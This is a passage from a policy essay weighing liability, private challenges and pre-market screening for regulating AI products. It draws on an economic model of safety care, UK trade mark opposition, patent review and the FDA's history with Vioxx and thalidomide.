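The general argument for using both methods is that liability alone is best only if the company is certain to face a lawsuit and can pay in full, while a standard alone is enough only if the threat of lawsuits is very weak. Most products probably fall between these cases, where a moderate standard sets a minimum and liability makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, reached a similar result for taxes on risky activities, finding that liability should apply in full and the tax should make up only for the lawsuits that nobody brings.

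### How far lawsuits fall short

The same function gives a measure of how much more likely an accident becomes when lawsuits are a company's only reason to take care. The function is p(x) = e^(−kx), where x is the dollars spent on care and k measures how effective care is. If a company expects to pay H after an accident, another dollar of care saves it k · e^(−kx) · H. It stops spending when that saving falls to one dollar, so the accident probability is then 1/(kH).

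For society, H is the full harm, and the ideal probability is 1/(kh). For a company that faces only lawsuits, H is q · min(h, y). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the dilution factor:

h / (q · min(h, y))

Since k cancels out, a regulator can calculate this factor without knowing how well safety measures work. The formula holds as long as the company buys some care. If k · q · min(h, y) is less than 1, even the first dollar of care isn't worth spending, so the company takes none.

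Three invented cases illustrate the range.

| Illustration | Harm | Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Accident probability compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot injures a user | $10 million | More than $10 million | 65% | 1.5 times |
| A model helps to cause a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 50% | 20 times |
| A shopping agent costs 50 million people $2 each | $100 million | More than $100 million | 0 | The company takes no care |
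| The same, with a class action | $100 million | More than $100 million | 30% | 3.3 times |

In Shavell's example, a uniform standard costs about as much as a dilution factor of 1.65 across all companies, and the chatbot injury is close to that break-even point. If chatbot companies differ as widely as the companies in his example, a standard alone would do about as well as lawsuits alone.

The catastrophe is far from the break-even point. Suppose every $10 million the developer spends on safety cuts the probability of the catastrophe by 63%. If lawsuits were its only incentive, the developer would spend $30 million less than the ideal amount, which would raise the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm from $10 million to $200 million. Making it easier to sue would help, but even if a lawsuit were certain, the probability would still be 10 times the ideal level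 because the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

Competition may make this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, whichever deploys first. The shared loss therefore does not affect their decision to race. In the model, developers become more cautious if they must deposit a large sum before deployment and get it back only once the system has proved safe.

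For the shopping agent, a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of all the victims, would give the company some reason to take care. A legislature could also raise damages to offset the remaining dilution.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The factor depends on the shape of p(x). If care had more sharply diminishing returns, so that the probability fell as 1/(1 + kx), the factor would be the square root of the one above. The catastrophe would be 4.5 times as likely as is ideal, overcharging by the agent, with a class action, 1.8 times, and the chatbot injury 1.2 times. The cases stay in the same order, which I trust more than the exact numbers.

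Shavell also assumed that companies obey the standard, and remarked that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. That is reasonable when the dilution factor is 1.5, but when it is 20, a few disobedient companies can greatly raise the average risk. If one developer in twenty ignored an ideal standard and faced only the threat of lawsuits, the average probability of a catastrophe would be almost twice the ideal (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95).

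The regulator in the model cannot see any single company's potential harm but knows how harms are spread across the industry. That assumption is optimistic for new AI systems. In Shavell's example, a regulator who thought all the harms were a tenth of their true size would set the standard at $63, and the cost per company would rise from $96 to $163. A regulator who thought they were ten times their true size would set it at $109, and the cost would rise to $110. The increase in cost from guessing too low is nearly five times the increase from guessing too high.

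But these sums leave out the product's value. A regulator who overestimates the danger may keep useful products off the market. Medicine regulators have long had to weigh such false alarms against missed dangers. Lawsuits can discourage useful products too, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that safety standards can raise welfare by reducing the risk of litigation.

Money is a poor measure of some losses. If courts compensated only half of what the injured chatbot user really suffered, the dilution factor would double to about 3. For a catastrophe that kills many people, any figure for h is open to dispute. If the true loss were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the factor would rise to 200. A regulator would then have reason to require more care, but a developer facing only lawsuits would change nothing, because it still couldn't lose more than its $100 billion. The formula also treats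 a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million, though most people would pay more than $1 million to avoid the gamble.

In Shavell's model, a single company takes all the care, whereas AI products usually involve a developer and several deployers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers what happens when the law makes a model's provider liable for accidents. Total spending on safety can rise or fall, depending on the nature of the companies' safety costs, or stay the same if the provider recovers the cost of liability by charging downstream companies more for access. A regulator who calculates the factor for a developer should therefore check whether the developer's contracts pass that cost on to other companies.

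More liability is not always better when the authority can also decide who gets access to a model and when. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, modelled AI that can help both attackers and defenders. In the main case, full liability is best if defenders get access long enough before attackers do. But a long head start also keeps the model from other users, so a shorter one with only partial liability may be better.

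### When the regulator and the company know different things

So far the model has assumed that the company knows everything about its own risk. In an extension, Shavell split the harm into two parts. The company knows the first part, which is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $90,000. Only the regulator knows the second part, which is the same for all companies and may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The best companies can do is assume the second part equals its average, $10,000.

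With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standards are as follows.

| The part only the regulator knows | Standard alone | Standard combined with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

Liability alone still does better than these standards alone. But when the danger is greater than companies think, the regulator should add a much higher standard, since the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company guard against something it doesn't know about. When the danger is smaller than they think, fear of lawsuits already makes companies more careful than they need to be, and the regulator should require nothing.

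The power grid fits this version of the model fairly well. A developer knows what its AI can do, while a government's security agencies may know which control systems attackers are studying. A regulator could often address this gap by telling the developer what the agencies know. Shavell assumed that it could not, because technical information about risk can be hard to convey, and with the power grid, secrecy may be another obstacle. If the information is easy to convey and can be shared, a warning could achieve much of what a higher standard would.

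### What it costs to check

The model leaves out administrative cost, which usually favours liability. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gave the example of fire sprinklers in restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $3,000. If checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, which happens to 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant.

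Random inspections reduce the difference but don't remove it. When more restaurants install sprinklers, courts have fewer fires to look into, but inspectors have to keep visiting as often as before or restaurants will stop installing sprinklers. Because courts examine so few restaurants, they can examine each one more closely, which is one reason Shavell gave for letting victims sue companies that have met the official standard.

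Challenge has the advantage over screening when there are many companies to inspect and few accidents to investigate. Biased hiring software involves many companies. Checking 100,000 employers at $5,000 each would cost $500 million, so an inspector would have to choose a sample. The shopping agent has too many victims for individual lawsuits to be cheap.

Frontier models are few, and each can do enormous harm. In the catastrophe illustration, relying on lawsuits alone costs society $160 million more per model than the ideal, after subtracting the developer's savings on safety from the extra expected harm. An official check that secured the ideal level of care would be worth its cost at $5 million per model, and even at $100 million.

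## What can be left to challengers: patent and trade mark offices

Trade mark law has an unusually explicit division of work between officials and challengers. A trade mark is a name, logo or other sign that shows customers which company a product comes from, and its registered owner can stop other companies from using it. An office can make two kinds of mistake when it registers one. It may give a single company control of a word that every trader needs, or it may accept a sign too similar to one another company already owns.

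Lawyers call a defect in the sign itself an absolute ground for refusal, and a conflict with someone else's earlier right a relative ground. The United Kingdom gave examples of absolute grounds in a 2009 paper for an international trade mark committee. "Best value ever" is only promotion and does not identify a company. A clothing mark that includes the word "cotton" would mislead buyers if the clothes contained none.

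Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/1001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the EU trade mark office checks every application for absolute grounds on its own initiative. It refuses a mark for resembling an earlier one only if the earlier mark's owner pays a fee and opposes the application within three months of its publication. Anyone may send the office observations about absolute grounds, but this does not make them a party to the case.

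The seven questions explain this division fairly well. If an office let one bakery register "fresh bread", every other bakery would lose a little, and each would prefer that another one pay for the objection. The owner of an earlier mark is much better placed to object, because it knows its mark, could lose customers, and has a legal right that the newcomer would infringe.

### The British change of 2007

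Until October 2007, British examiners screened for both kinds of defect. They checked each new application against the registers and objected whenever they found a similar earlier mark, whether or not its owner cared. About 15% of applications, some 4,500 a year, failed for this reason, according to the Department of Trade and Industry's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Trade Marks (Relative Grounds) Order 2007* (2007).

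Many of these refusals protected nobody. Examiners had to take into account EU-wide marks, which were multiplying quickly and whose owners might do no business in Britain. They also could not tell from a register whether a company was using its mark, and the owner of a mark more than five years old can normally oppose a newcomer only by showing that it has used the mark. The office was therefore refusing some applications to protect owners who had no right to object themselves.

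Since 1 October 2007 the UK trade mark office has not been allowed to refuse a mark on relative grounds, meaning conflict with an earlier right, unless the owner of that right objects in opposition proceedings. The order that made this change (text available from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency) still lets the office search for earlier marks and tell people what it finds. Examiners kept searching and sent the results to the applicant. If the applicant went ahead, they notified the owners of earlier British marks. The office continued to do the search because it could do it cheaply for everyone, while owners decided whether to object because they knew whether the conflict mattered to their business.

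The government had rejected a similar change a few years earlier, partly because opposing an application took too much time and money. In 2004 the office began to give both sides an early opinion on who was likely to win, and about half of all oppositions then ended before anyone had to file evidence. The government decided to rely on challenges only after making them cheaper. It expected oppositions to rise from about 1,000 to 2,000 a year, with only about 300 needing a full decision.

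Critics thought the government was passing its own costs to companies. The Lawyer's *Trademark changes good for lawyers, bad for owners* warned that owners would have to watch for new applications themselves, and that owners of EU-wide marks would have to pay £50 per mark for notifications. The government accepted that an opposition typically costs a company much more than answering an examiner's objection, but expected far fewer applications to be challenged.

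#### What happened afterwards

Oppositions rose less than the government had forecast. The trade mark blog Class 46's *Change in UK relative grounds practice* (2008) cites an official who told the blog that after one year owners were opposing just under 6% of published applications. This was about twice the earlier opposition rate, but only a fifth of the earlier rate of objections of all kinds, including those from examiners. In *Trade Mark Cluttering* (2012), von Graevenitz, Greenhalgh and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 3.0% in 2006 to 4.2% in 2008, but warned that their data might be incomplete. The IPO's *Request for information about trade mark procedures* (2013) reports that the office received 1,512 new oppositions in 2011.

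So about 500 extra oppositions a year had replaced about 4,500 refusals. Either most of the refusals had been unnecessary, or many owners were letting harmful conflicts pass. The first explanation fits the evidence somewhat better, because owners who miss the chance to oppose can later ask the office to cancel the new mark, and such requests did not increase in the first year. But one year is a short time, and an owner who couldn't afford an opposition might not have been able to afford a cancellation request either. Von Graevenitz and colleagues had no data on how many of the newly registered marks would have failed under the old system.

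Von Graevenitz and colleagues found a possible side effect of the old screening. After the change, British applicants faced more opposition relative to foreign applicants at the British office, and less at the EU office. British companies may previously have taken their riskier applications to the EU office to avoid British examiners. The researchers said this explanation needed more thorough testing, since applicants at the EU office faced much more opposition from trade mark owners. If it is correct, strict screening had moved some conflicts to the EU office without preventing them.

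The system has since handled far more applications. In 2024, the office received 173,180 applications and owners filed 6,695 oppositions, a ratio of about 3.9%, according to the UK IPO's *Facts and figures* (2025). Few of these disputes need an official ruling. *Statistics on undefended oppositions, no decision and ending with a hearing* (2024) counts 12,407 oppositions between January 2022 and June 2023, but only 3,922 defences and 1,033 full decisions, some of them in other kinds of dispute. The basic fee for an opposition based on a similar earlier mark was £100 until it rose to £125, according to CITMA's *UK IPO announces first trade mark fee increase in nearly three decades*.

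#### The people who cannot oppose

The usual legal test for a conflict between similar marks is whether the public would confuse them, but members of the public cannot oppose a mark on this ground. They depend on the owner of the earlier mark to object, which works as long as the owner loses money when shoppers are confused. But the owner can also make a deal with the applicant. In the year after the British change, twice as many applicants responded to an opposition by entering a pause for negotiation as by filing an immediate defence. Two companies could agree to share the market under similar names, and some shoppers would still buy the wrong product.

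That risk is probably worth taking for biscuits, but regulators do not take it for medicines. Von Graevenitz and colleagues recount how the US Food and Drug Administration made AstraZeneca rename its heartburn drug Losec because it sounded like Lasix, a drug for high blood pressure. The company chose Prilosec, which a pharmacist later confused with Prozac. Unlike a shopper who buys the wrong biscuits, a patient who takes the wrong pill may not be able to undo the harm, and neither drug company suffers it. The agency therefore checks drug names itself, even though the companies could oppose each other's names at the trade mark office.

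### Rational ignorance

Patent offices examine every application for conflicts with earlier work, but not very thoroughly. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. The invention has to be new and not obvious, so the examiner must search for earlier inventions that would disqualify it. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reported that American examiners spent an average of 18 hours on an application, spread over two to three years. When courts later ruled on a patent's validity, they found it invalid 46% of the time.

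Lemley argued that this did not justify more careful examination, because hardly any patents matter. About 2 million American patents were in force, but owners filed only about 1,600 patent lawsuits a year, and about 100 went to trial. He estimated that at most 2% of patents are ever the subject of a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2% reach trial. Most of the rest are never even licensed. Lawsuits are very expensive, with a median cost of about $1.5 million for each side through trial and appeal, but they involve only patents that somebody cares about. Examiners would spend most of any extra work on patents that everyone will forget. Lemley thought that the patent office was rationally ignorant, which is economists' term for doing without information that would cost more than it is worth.

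The argument depends on how many lawsuits extra examination would prevent. If doubling the examiners' time cost $2,000 for each of 275,000 applications, the total would be $550 million a year, or about $344,000 for each of the 1,600 lawsuits. By Lemley's figures, a lawsuit that ends after the parties have exchanged evidence costs the two sides together about $1.6 million. The extra time would pay for itself if it prevented a little more than one lawsuit in five.

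Lemley had to guess at relationships that Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, could study using data on individual applications and examiners. Examiners get less time for each application after a promotion, and in related work Frakes and Wasserman found that the same examiners then granted more patents, including more doubtful ones. They calculated that giving examiners more time would save more in later lawsuits and application costs than it would cost, the opposite of Lemley's conclusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agrees that some of Lemley's approximations were wrong.

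*Do Patent Lawsuits Target Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman 2019) concludes that invalid patents are substantially more likely than valid ones to end up in court. This supports relying on challenges, because expensive court review reaches the patents that need it. But it also strengthens the case for screening, because an examiner who rejects a bad application prevents more litigation than the average figure of 2% suggests.

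Lemley's calculation also treats a patent that never reaches court as nearly harmless. But a small company that cannot tell whether a patent would survive a lawsuit may abandon a product or pay for a licence it does not need, and counting lawsuits misses this harm. Baharad and Parchomovsky (2025) complain that because courts invalidate about half of all litigated patents, competitors face "a sea of uncertainty" about the rest.

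Even so, patents suit this approach better than most products do. The office publishes them, and an owner who wants money from a company has to tell the company. The company then knows about the patent and whom to challenge, and has a reason to look for evidence the examiner missed.

### Why rivals leave bad patents alone

A company with a motive to challenge a patent may not have a strong enough one. *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents* (2004), by the economist Joseph Farrell and the lawyer Robert Merges, explained why lawsuits would not reliably correct the patent office's mistakes. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, once a court has found a patent invalid, its owner generally cannot enforce it against anyone else. A company that wins such a case therefore frees all its competitors from the patent, including those that paid nothing towards the lawsuit.

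Suppose ten companies would each pay $2 million in royalties over the life of a bad patent. A challenge that costs $1.5 million and has a 46% chance of success would save each company $920,000 on average, or $9.2 million across all ten, so no single company has a financial reason to sue. If somebody does sue, the patent's owner can justify spending much more on the case than the challenger can, because the owner has $20 million at stake.

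Farrell and Merges pointed out that the challenger's motive may be weaker still. If every competitor pays the same royalty on each product, they can all raise their prices by about the same amount. Customers who have never heard of the patent then bear most of the cost, so a company that looks like the obvious challenger may not mind the royalty much.

### A reward for the first challenger

American drug law deals with this problem by giving the first challenger a benefit that its rivals do not get. Before the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, lawsuits over drug patents were rare because generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name medicines, were rare. The Act made it easier to get a generic approved. A company that seeks approval before the brand's patents expire can declare that they are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. The brand's owner then has 45 days to sue, and if it does,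 the Food and Drug Administration must usually wait up to 30 months before giving final approval.

The first company to file such a challenge can earn 180 days of exclusivity, during which the agency may not approve competing generics that also challenge the patents. The challenger then competes only with the brand-name company, so it can charge much more than it could with many rivals. The Supreme Court has said the period may be worth several hundred million dollars. Other companies still benefit from a successful challenge, but only after the first has had time to recover its costs and make a profit.

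*Evergreening, Patent Challenges, and Effective Market Life in Pharmaceuticals* (2012), by Scott Hemphill and Bhaven Sampat, examines which patents attract these challenges. Generic companies more often challenged patents on drugs with high sales. For a given drug, they tended to challenge weaker patents and those that expired later. Brand-name companies often add such patents after the original one, for example on a coating or a new dose, to keep competitors out for longer. Yet the time drugs spent on the market before generic competition had hardly changed over a decade. Hemphill and Sampat concluded that challengers mostly cancelled out the extra protection that companies sought from later patents.

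However, the value of six months without competition from other generics depends on the drug's sales, so it may not cover the cost of challenging a weak patent on a drug with few patients. Such a patent may be just as unjustified as one on a best-selling drug, but the examiner's decision on it is likely to be final.

### Paying the challenger to stop

A reward can bring a challenger to court without stopping it from settling. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year from a brand-name drug. If a challenger wins and sells a generic, the company might earn $250 million a year and the challenger $100 million. Their combined earnings would fall by $150 million, mainly because customers would pay less. If the company instead pays the challenger $150 million a year to stay off the market, it keeps $350 million, and both earn more than if the challenger had won. Customers, who would have gained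 most from the challenge, have no part in the deal.

The Supreme Court considered such a deal in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, had sued generic drug makers that challenged its patent. In 2006 the generic drug makers agreed to stay off the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay one company $12 million, another $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, called those services a cover for payments to delay competition.

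The Court held, by five votes to three, that such payments can break competition law even if the deal lets generics in before the patent expires. A company that pays a large, unexplained sum to end a challenge may well doubt that its patent would survive. But the Court refused to presume that the payments are illegal, so the Commission has to prove the harm in each case. The Court also noted a weakness in the 180-day reward: later challengers cannot get it, so a brand that pays off the first challenger removes the one with the strongest motive to contest the patent.

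The Commission could act because it didn't need a private challenger. Since 2003, drug companies have had to send it copies of such settlements. An authority that leaves a harm to challengers therefore still has reason to screen for private deals that end challenges at the public's expense. Reading settlements takes far less work than re-examining every drug patent.

### Cheaper challenges at the patent office

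A legislature can make challenges cheaper instead of paying challengers more. In 1999 Congress let outsiders take part when the patent office re-examined a patent. Lemley predicted in 2001 that virtually nobody would use this procedure, because a challenger who lost there could not contest the patent's validity again in court. Congress replaced it in 2011 with inter partes review, a trial before specialist judges at the office. A challenger may rely on earlier patents and publications, and the judges normally must decide within a year of accepting the case.

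Twenty-five years after his first article on the subject, Lemley reports in *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026) that the reviews are cheaper and quicker than jury trials, so companies use them more often and settle them less. The review judges, whom patent owners called "death squads", invalidated patents at a steady 42% between 2012 and 2024, virtually the same rate as the courts. Good patents evidently did not become easier to defeat when challenges became cheaper.

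Anyone except the patent's owner can ask for a review, including people with no commercial interest. The federal courts are stricter about who can appeal. In 2014 an appeals court refused to hear Consumer Watchdog, a group that had used the older procedure against a stem cell patent and lost, because the patent had not injured the group itself. A campaigner can therefore bring a case at the office but may be unable to appeal a wrong decision.

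Since 2025 the office has made reviews much harder to obtain. In March of that year its acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, began to decide personally whether to reject requests for reasons other than their merits. In June, Stewart turned away a challenge to a patent that had been in force since 2012, reasoning that its owner had "settled expectations" and the challenger had known about it for years. In October a new director, John Squires, began deciding himself whether to open each review, a decision that judges had previously made. The office also proposed a rule that would make challengers give up their main validity arguments in other forums. Lemley had expected in 1999 that much the same condition would deter challengers. The proposed rule would also generally protect a patent that had survived one challenge from further reviews, even if somebody else had brought the first challenge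 and argued it badly.

By July 2026, Lemley was describing inter partes review as the usual way to resolve disputes over validity "at least until the second Trump administration came along". Congress had not changed patent law since 2011, but the office could close most of this route by itself, because its director has discretion to refuse a review and the statute bars ordinary appeals against refusals. Challengers can still go to court, at a far higher cost. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, and they do not get more time when reviews become harder to obtain. A regulator that skips a check because others can bring a cheap challenge should find out who can withdraw that option.

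### The conditions for relying on challengers

Challenges worked best in these offices when the law required publication, somebody notified the likely challenger, the procedure was cheap, and one party had a lot to lose. British trade mark opposition met all four conditions. Patent lawsuits are expensive, and when a patent's cost is spread across many companies and their customers, often no single party has enough to lose. The 180-day reward gave one party enough at stake to challenge patents on best-selling drugs, but brand-name companies could then pay that party off.

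Officials did much of the work that made challenges possible. In Britain they still searched the register, notified owners and ran the tribunal. According to Mondaq's *UK trade marks 2022 in review*, when the office matched an application with any earlier mark in 2021 and 2022, it found about four matches on average. A government that stopped screening for a harm without providing similar help would be relying on the people affected to find it themselves.

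Few AI harms have an equivalent of the trade mark register. The office can notify owners because it has a list of them and can compare a new mark with theirs before the mark does any damage. Nobody has a list of the people a chatbot will make false statements about. The job applicants would be easier to notify, since the employer has all their names, but each would still need an affordable way to have someone examine the rankings.

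The offices can also tolerate mistakes, because a later decision can cancel a trade mark or a patent. In the meantime, companies may lose sales and customers may pay too much, but this harm is seldom irreversible. An office can revoke a wrongly approved patent on a method for controlling a power grid even ten years later, whereas a regulator that wrongly clears an AI model able to help someone attack the grid cannot undo a resulting blackout.

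## What must be checked before sale: the case of medicines

Medicines lack two features that let trade mark and patent offices rely on challengers. No later decision can undo a heart attack, and a patient who has one usually cannot tell whether a medicine caused it.

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) from 1999 until September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The evidence that ended its sale came from a trial testing whether Vioxx stopped growths in the bowel from coming back. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,287 patients to Vioxx and 1,299 to a dummy pill. Of the patients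 on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another illness linked to blood clots, compared with 26 on the dummy pill, or 1.50 cases per 100 patients a year compared with 0.78.

At the lower rate, about 24 of the 46 Vioxx patients would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody could tell which 24. The chance that Vioxx had caused any one patient's illness was therefore about 48%, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. Doctors could hardly have detected the harm either, since a doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra case about every seven years.

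Small individual risks can add up to a disaster. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, David Graham, a scientist in the drug safety office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told the Senate that because millions of people would take the drug and heart attacks are common, even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) estimated that there were between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death in the United States, of which 30% to 40% were probably fatal. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed these estimates at the hearing. Graham had applied the risks from two Merck trials to all American users, many of whom may have taken the drug differently from the trial patients. His own study of patient records, which compared Vioxx with a similar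 painkiller, produced an estimate of nearly 28,000 extra cases.

Thousands of patients did sue, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. But most of the patients sued only after the clinical trial had provided the comparison that no patient could make alone.

### Looking for harm in groups

Individual reports work better when a drug causes a rare and striking illness than when it causes a common one. Healthy livers seldom fail suddenly, so doctors noticed when the diabetes drug Rezulin destroyed patients' livers. Doctors don't suspect a drug when a 70-year-old has a heart attack, because heart attacks are common at that age. Doctors and patients report fewer than one in ten serious drug reactions of any kind, according to Moslemzadeh and colleagues.

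Researchers tested whether British medical records could have revealed the Vioxx risk sooner. One method compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use months earlier. It would have given a warning after two years of sales. A second method, which compared patients who fell ill with similar patients who did not, would have given one after three years. The estimates of the increase in risk differed widely, at 83% and 18%, and the researchers knew in advance which drug and which illnesses to examine. Still, either warning would have come well before Vioxx was withdrawn in September 2004.

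A trial also needs the right comparison group. In 2000 Merck gave the FDA results from a trial in which 0.5% of Vioxx patients had heart attacks, against 0.1% of patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. As *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts, the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or Vioxx had raised it. Vioxx's label did not warn of the risk until April 2002.

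### How American screening grew

Vioxx had passed one of the world's most demanding official drug reviews. Congress built the review system in stages, and two disasters did much to shape it.

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA sent most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles.

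No law required a company to test a medicine before selling it. Massengill's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines that contained alcohol. According to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*, the company paid a fine of $26,000, which is about $250 for each death.

These victims were much easier to identify than those of Vioxx, and doctors traced the deaths to the product within weeks. But a simple test on animals would have revealed the poison before anyone drank it. A drug bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, and according to the FDA, the public outcry got it passed. The resulting 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required a company to give the agency evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

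Thalidomide exposed the limits of that law. Companies outside the United States sold it for morning sickness, among other uses, and Graham estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 children were born with defects between 1957 and 1961. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to clear it for sale in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, counts 17 such births there. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug, barred its sale without the agency's approval, and required "substantial evidence" that it worked.

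The thalidomide disaster led to a demand for proof that drugs work, although the problem was safety and existing law had already kept thalidomide off the American market. There was still a case for requiring such proof, because patients are as badly placed to notice a useless drug as a slightly dangerous one. Many illnesses get better without treatment, so somebody who takes a worthless pill and recovers will probably recommend it to friends.

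### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof now changes as a drug moves from the laboratory to the pharmacy.

| Stage | What happens | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for trials | The company submits laboratory and animal results | The company must show that testing on people is reasonably safe, but it may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects |
| Trials on people | Usually three phases, from a few dozen people to several hundred or several thousand | The company pays for the trials and collects the evidence |
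| Approval | FDA experts review the results, usually for 6 to 10 months | The company must prove that the drug works for a named illness and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| After sale | The FDA collects reports, studies medical records and can require further studies | In practice, the FDA must show that the drug is too dangerous |

Before the main trials, the company and FDA staff agree on an endpoint, the result that will count as success. It might be survival after five years, or a surrogate such as a smaller tumour, which takes less time to measure but may not mean that patients live longer.

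The FDA is strongest just before approval, because the company cannot earn anything from a drug until it is approved. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that both the agency's power and its success in using it fall sharply once a drug is on sale. But trials before sale can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

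Graham blamed part of the Vioxx disaster on this change in the burden of proof. Before approving a drug, the FDA wants strong statistical evidence that it works, usually at the 95% level, which protects patients from useless drugs. He said the agency then applied the same standard to evidence of danger, so a drug that was probably harmful stayed on sale until someone could prove the harm. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella unless the chance of rain was at least 95%. The comparison is loose, because a statistical test does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous, but he was right that this standard favors keeping a drug on sale when its safety is in doubt. Graham also objected that the office that had approved a drug decided whether to act against it, since acting would mean admitting its own mistake.

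### Dietary supplements

American law treats vitamins, herbal pills and other dietary supplements in almost the opposite way. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, companies can sell them without approval. A company must notify the FDA before using certain new ingredients, but the agency can remove a supplement as unsafe only if it shows that the product presents a significant or unreasonable risk.

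Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, shows how long that can take. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997, after reports of strokes, heart attacks and deaths, but did not ban it until 2004. No law required manufacturers to pass complaints on to the FDA, and one of them, Metabolife, had not passed on more than 14,000 it received about its product. A company challenged the ban in court, and the FDA did not win on appeal until 2006. That year Congress required supplement companies to report serious harm.

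Andrew Geller and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements*, estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency departments each year. Some supplements contain undeclared medicines. Jenna Tucker and colleagues (2018) counted 776 of these in FDA warnings from 2007 to 2016 and found that fewer than half had led to a recall.

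Prescription drugs send far more people to hospital than supplements do, partly because they are stronger and sicker people take them, so these figures do not show that every vitamin pill needs a clinical trial. But counts of emergency visits include only harms that a doctor can link to a supplement during the visit. If a popular herb raised the risk of heart attacks, as Vioxx did, there might be no trial to show it, because the law does not require one.

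### The two errors

A regulator that screens products can make two kinds of error. It can approve a harmful or useless product, or it can hold back a good one.

The victims of a bad approval may be hard to identify individually, but once researchers have found the harm, there are patients to interview and officials to blame. The victims of a delay go unnoticed. If someone dies of a heart attack two years before the FDA approves a drug that would have prevented it, the death is attributed to heart disease, and the family has no reason to call the FDA. Officials who want to avoid criticism will therefore tend to be too cautious.

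The drug's maker does have reason to complain about a delay, and usually has the money to do so. Nobody complains about a drug that no company developed because the trials would have cost too much, and the best-known estimate of the cost of screening is largely about such drugs. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 afterwards. His model, based on earlier trends in the market, predicted no such fall. He found little sign that the share of useless drugs had dropped, and calculated that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their prescriptions.

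Later research partly supports this. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. American regulation may therefore have doubled the cost of a new drug, but much of the decline had other causes. Peltzman's before-and-after comparison could not separate these from the effect of regulation.

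His finding about useless drugs looks weaker. He judged drugs partly by whether doctors kept prescribing them, assuming that doctors learn from experience. But a doctor cannot easily learn from 20 patients whether a pill works, for the same reason that a doctor could not detect the harm from Vioxx. After expert panels reviewed the drugs that companies had brought to market between 1938 and 1962, the FDA classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective.

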